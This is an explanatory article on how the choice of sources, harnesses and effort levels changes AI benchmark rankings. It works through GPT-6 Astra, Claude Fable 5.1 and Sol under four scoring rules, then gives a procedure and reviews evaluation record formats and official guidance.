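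The test covers the work of only one research organization, Epoch AI, and Fable 5.2 may be especially good at that kind of work. The October round also had only 11 tasks. If the November round had the same number, the 17-point gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the differences on individual tasks was below about 25 points.

Even so, the result shows how far off an estimate for a missing score can be. If GPT-6.2 Astra had not taken the November test, equating would have predicted a score of about 82% for it, the same as for Fable 5.2. It actually scored 65%.

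## One comparison worked under four sets of rules

OpenAI's launch table puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on most tests, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Fable 5.1 ahead on both of its main indexes. The example below compares these two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, under four sets of rules to find out how much of this disagreement comes from the choice of scores.

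Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released newer models in November 2026, but the September models make a better example because their scores come from a wider mix of sources. A shorter comparison of the November models follows.

### The scores

| Benchmark | Source | Version and setup | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | OpenAI | 198 questions, best effort level | 81.2%, experts in each field |
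| ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI and ARC Prize | Semi-private games, two harnesses | Median number of actions by players who completed each level |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI | Apparently version 2, with 41 private problems | None used |
| AutomationBench | OpenAI | Best effort level | None used |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | OpenAI, with Anthropic's score for Fable 5.1 | Version 0.1 | None used |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Fable 5.1 | None used |

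AutomationBench tests whether agents can carry out office automation tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether they can plan a scientific investigation, run it and check the results. All the scores date from September 2026, except Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, which is from July.

The AutomationBench scores come from a blog post by the software company Vellum, which copied them from OpenAI's table. Fable 5.1's science score comes from Vellum's copy of Anthropic's table. Anthropic's table also lists 22.4% for Sol, the same figure that The Next Web (2026) took from OpenAI. The match doesn't confirm the score, because one developer may have copied it from the other.

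### Four ways to fill the table

The first rule accepts any score in a developer's launch post, including scores for competing models. The second accepts only official leaderboards that test every model with the same harness. The third accepts scores from tests run by anyone other than the model's developer, with a shared harness if there is one. The fourth takes the highest score from any source.

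Each cell below lists Astra, Fable 5.1 and Sol, in that order. A dash means the sources in the example gave no suitable score, although someone else may have run the test.

| Benchmark | Launch posts | Official, same harness | Independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0 / 93.7 / 94.6 | – | – | 96.0 / 93.7 / 94.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 / – / 7.8 | 62.7 / – / 7.8 | 62.7 / – / 7.8 | 99.99 / – / 38.3 |
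| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 / 83 / 83 | – | – | 97.6 / 87.8 / 83 |
| AutomationBench | 41.4 / 31.4 / 18.1 | – | – | 41.4 / 31.4 / 18.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 64.6 / 52.6 / 22.4 | – | – | 64.6 / 52.6 / 22.4 |
| Coding Agent Index | – | – | 67 / 70 / 65 | 67 / 70 / 65 |

The Coding Agent Index is also an official leaderboard, but it fails the second rule because the models ran in different harnesses. Sol's score of 65 is inferred from Artificial Analysis' statement that Astra scored two points higher.

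The ranking uses the average gap between each pair of models on the benchmarks where both have scores. In the launch posts, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.3, 14.6, 10.0 and 12.0 points, an average of 9.7.

| Rule | Order | Leader's margin over second place | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch posts | Astra, Fable 5.1, Sol | 9.7 | About 5 |
| Official, same harness | Astra, Sol (Fable 5.1 unranked) | 54.9 | About 10 |
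| Independent | Fable 5.1, Astra, Sol | 3.0 | About 10 |
| Highest | Astra, Fable 5.1, Sol | 6.2 | About 4 |

The margins of error are rough. For GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, they are based on the number of questions. For Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic's table gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, and the example uses 4 points for each model. For the other three benchmarks, the example uses an assumed standard error of 5 points for each gap between two models. If the standard error for AutomationBench were actually 10 points, the first margin of error would rise from about 5 to 6.5, still well below Astra's lead.

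Astra beats Sol under all four rules. Astra still leads Sol on every benchmark if we exclude ARC-AGI-3, where the launch table compares different harnesses. Fable 5.1 also beats Sol under the three rules that rank both. Only the order of Astra and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule.

### The cells that change the result

Fable 5.1 ranks first under the independent rule because of its only independent score in the table, a 70 on the Coding Agent Index. Its 3-point lead is well within the assumed error. If the index consisted of pass-or-fail tasks that each model attempted once, it would need about 1,900 tasks for a lead that small to be statistically significant.

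Fable 5.1 is ranked on completely different tests under the two rules, because none of the six benchmarks has both a launch-post score and an independent score for it. The reversal therefore doesn't show that OpenAI treated Fable 5.1 unfairly. The simplest explanation is that Astra was better at mathematics, automation and science, while Fable 5.1 was about as good or slightly better at coding.

A later independent test offers some support for this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, leads Terminal-Bench-Science but is behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the overall index. The result shows the same strength in science, though the models are newer.

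The FrontierMath column has a smaller reversal, between Fable 5.1 and Sol. In the first version of OpenAI's launch post, Fable 5.1 led Sol 87.8% to 83%, a difference of two problems out of 41. In the second version it trailed 78% to 80.5%, a difference of one problem, and by the next evening both were at 83%. The "highest" rule restores Fable 5.1's lead by using 87.8%, a score that OpenAI had already withdrawn. It also cuts Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on this benchmark from 14.6 points to 9.8, which moves the lead from slightly above the margin of error to slightly below it.

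On ARC-AGI-3, the "highest" rule shrinks Astra's lead over Sol by about 30 points without any new test, because it uses Sol's 38.3% from the public games.

### How the models compare with people

All three models score 12.5 to 14.8 points above the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond. Only the launch posts and the "highest" rule include these scores, so the result can't be checked under the other two rules. Epoch AI once scored an older Claude model 10 points lower on this test than Anthropic had reported. Even a gap that large would leave all three models above the baseline, so their lead is probably real.

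The result for ARC-AGI-3 depends much more on the rule. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline player on 96% of levels with a harness that kept its reasoning, but its 62.7% result with the standard harness doesn't support the same claim. Anyone using the official leaderboard to decide whether Astra learns new games as efficiently as people would therefore reach a different answer depending on the harness.

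Neither benchmark shows whether the models can replace an employee. In October, Epoch AI tested Astra and Fable 5.1 on its own work, and each met 65% of the requirements on average. The models can therefore outperform experts on science questions and still fall short of the standard for a research organization's staff.

### Testing the ranking under other rules

There are other reasonable rules besides these four. The next table shows Astra's average lead over Fable 5.1, recalculated with one change at a time. A negative number means Fable 5.1 leads.

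| Starting rule | Change | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Launch posts | None | +9.7 |
| Launch posts | Leave out FrontierMath | +8.1 |
| Launch posts | Add Humanity's Last Exam with tools | +6.2 |
| Launch posts | Accept only scores from each model's own developer | +12.0 |
| Independent | None | −3.0 |
| Independent | Add the Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | −4.0 |
| Independent | Add the next version of that index instead | −1.5 |
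| Independent | Add Epoch AI's October test | −1.5 |

Astra stays ahead whenever the comparison starts from the launch posts, and Fable 5.1 stays ahead whenever it starts from independent tests. Small changes to the list of benchmarks don't resolve the disagreement.

The fourth row looks like the strongest result for Astra but rests on the least data. Three of Fable 5.1's four launch-post scores come from OpenAI, so the stricter rule leaves only Terminal-Bench-Science. The 12-point lead there is barely significant if each model's standard error is 4 points, and not significant if it is 4.5.

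The Intelligence Index changed the day after Astra's launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, added two tests of work with documents and gave more weight to private questions. Fable 5.1 had led Astra by 5 points on the old version, but the two were tied at 53 when Le Recul checked the new version a few days later. By November, Astra's score had risen to about 57, although the model had not changed.

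Independent tests of the first five benchmarks, with every model in the same harness, would help more than any further recalculation. Until someone runs them, a fair summary is that Astra was better than Sol, and Astra and Fable 5.1 led on different kinds of work.

### The November models

The newer comparison is between Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. All scores come from outside testers, though Google DeepMind created one of the benchmarks, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test.

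| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 65 | About 62 | 61 |
| Coding Agent Index | 58 | – | 59 |
| AA-3D (building interactive scenes) | 1271 | 1318 | – |
| AA-Robotics | 75 | 79 | – |
| Multimodal Knowledge Agent | 57 | – | 56 |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | 82 | 65 | – |

The Neon scores, and Fable 5.2's scores on the two tests that only it and Neon share, come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The 62 is an estimate based on GPT-6.2 Astra's 5-point gain over its predecessor. Fable 5.2's 65 comes from version 5.0.1 of the index, so it can't be compared with the 66 that Fable 5.1 scored on version 4.1.1.

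Fable 5.2 has the highest Intelligence Index score, but each of its rivals ranks first on a different test. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the GDPx ranking by Kan and colleagues. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on AutomationBench, with 56.3%. Copes's *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (2026) puts Neon second on SimpleBench.

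The ranking also depends on the date. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) was right on November 11, but by November 17 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 47 points more. EconoTimes gives Fable 5.2's 95% interval as 1,246 to 1,297. If Astra's interval is equally wide, a lead of about 36 points would be statistically significant, so the 47-point lead probably isn't due to chance.

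Choosing the highest effort level can also reverse a result. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh, the next and highest level. The older Gemini 4 Carbon scored 28.4% at high effort. Neon is 5 points ahead when both models use high effort, but 0.4 points behind when Neon uses xhigh and Carbon stays at high.

### A procedure for other comparisons

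1. **Write down the question and the rules first.** Someone asking which model is best at coding needs different columns from someone asking which model is best overall. Choosing the benchmarks after seeing the scores makes it easy to favor one model, even unintentionally. The September models were themselves chosen partly for their available scores, which favors models that many people test.

2. **Use one setup in each column.** Decide on the split, version, harness and effort level. If two harnesses answer different useful questions, as on ARC-AGI-3, give each its own column.

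3. **Keep a record of every published score.** Fable 5.1's FrontierMath cell needs three records, because OpenAI published three different scores within about a day. Each record should include the nine facts listed near the beginning, and whether another model answered blocked prompts. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* includes a chart in which Fable 5's rate of falling back on another model was 100% on one test, ProgramBench.

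4. **Mark copied scores and look for the originals.** The AutomationBench scores passed from OpenAI to Vellum before they reached the example. A copying error at either step would affect the ranking.

5. **Leave missing cells empty.** Fable 5.1 has no ARC-AGI-3 score in the example, and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% can't stand in for it just because Anthropic made both models. If equating supplies an estimate, it should be labeled as an estimate and kept apart from measured scores.

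6. **Repeat the analysis under other reasonable rules.** Report which conclusions change and which cells are responsible. If the leader changes, that belongs next to the ranking and not in an appendix.

A spreadsheet with one row per published score is enough for most of this. The final table should take its numbers from that sheet, so whoever compiles it can change a rule without collecting the scores again.

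### Every Eval Ever

Shared record formats can save people who compile comparisons much of this work. Every Eval Ever, released in February 2026, is a format for evaluation results and a public repository of them. A record can include the model's overall score and the question-by-question results that paired tests require.

The format has fields for the temperature, maximum output length, prompt template and reasoning settings. Another field records whether the model's developer, an outside party or both together ran the evaluation. Programs can convert results to it from several common harnesses, including EleutherAI's and Inspect, which Epoch AI uses.

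Reuel and colleagues used about 102,000 of the repository's results, from 30 organizations, to build Evaluation Cards. Most of these results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, even though the repository has fields for such settings. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Evaluation Cards looks for.

Users of the repository also have to recognize duplicates themselves. The same model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and anyone compiling a table who treats these as three models will split one model's scores across three rows. Evaluation Cards adds a step that matches such names.

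### Official guidance

In July 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published a guide on its website for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its guide tells evaluators to document:

- why they are running the evaluation and exactly what ability they want to measure
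- what each benchmark claims to measure, and how good the evidence for that claim is
- each change they make while improving the test procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results

The guide distinguishes producing answers from grading them. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers by the same standard, but whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on what they are testing. Identical settings suit a test of how models respond to one prompt, while a test of what each model can do may need different prompts to get each model's best answers.

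Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this distinction. They were scored the same way, and only the harness differed. Neither score is a mistake, but they shouldn't share a column in a comparison table.

The guide is less helpful for the rest of the example. It covers automated tests of language models and explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and the problems specific to testing agents. Five of the six benchmarks in the September table involve agents or allow a harness to affect the result, so a compiler who followed the guide would still need their own rules.

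For testing agents, the network refers evaluators to AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among other documents. The draft covers how to design harnesses and the isolated computers in which agents work. The network's advice on test procedures follows three principles from the draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should be kept under control.

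These principles can conflict. A shared harness serves the first and each developer's own tools often serve the second, but testing both ways costs about twice as much. An evaluator who can afford only one should pick the one that suits the question and record that choice with the score.

There is less evidence about how many evaluators follow the two official documents than about the use of Every Eval Ever. Both documents are guidance, and the NIST one is still a draft. Some of the same ideas have regulatory weight in Europe, where the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that the results of model evaluations are valid and reproducible.
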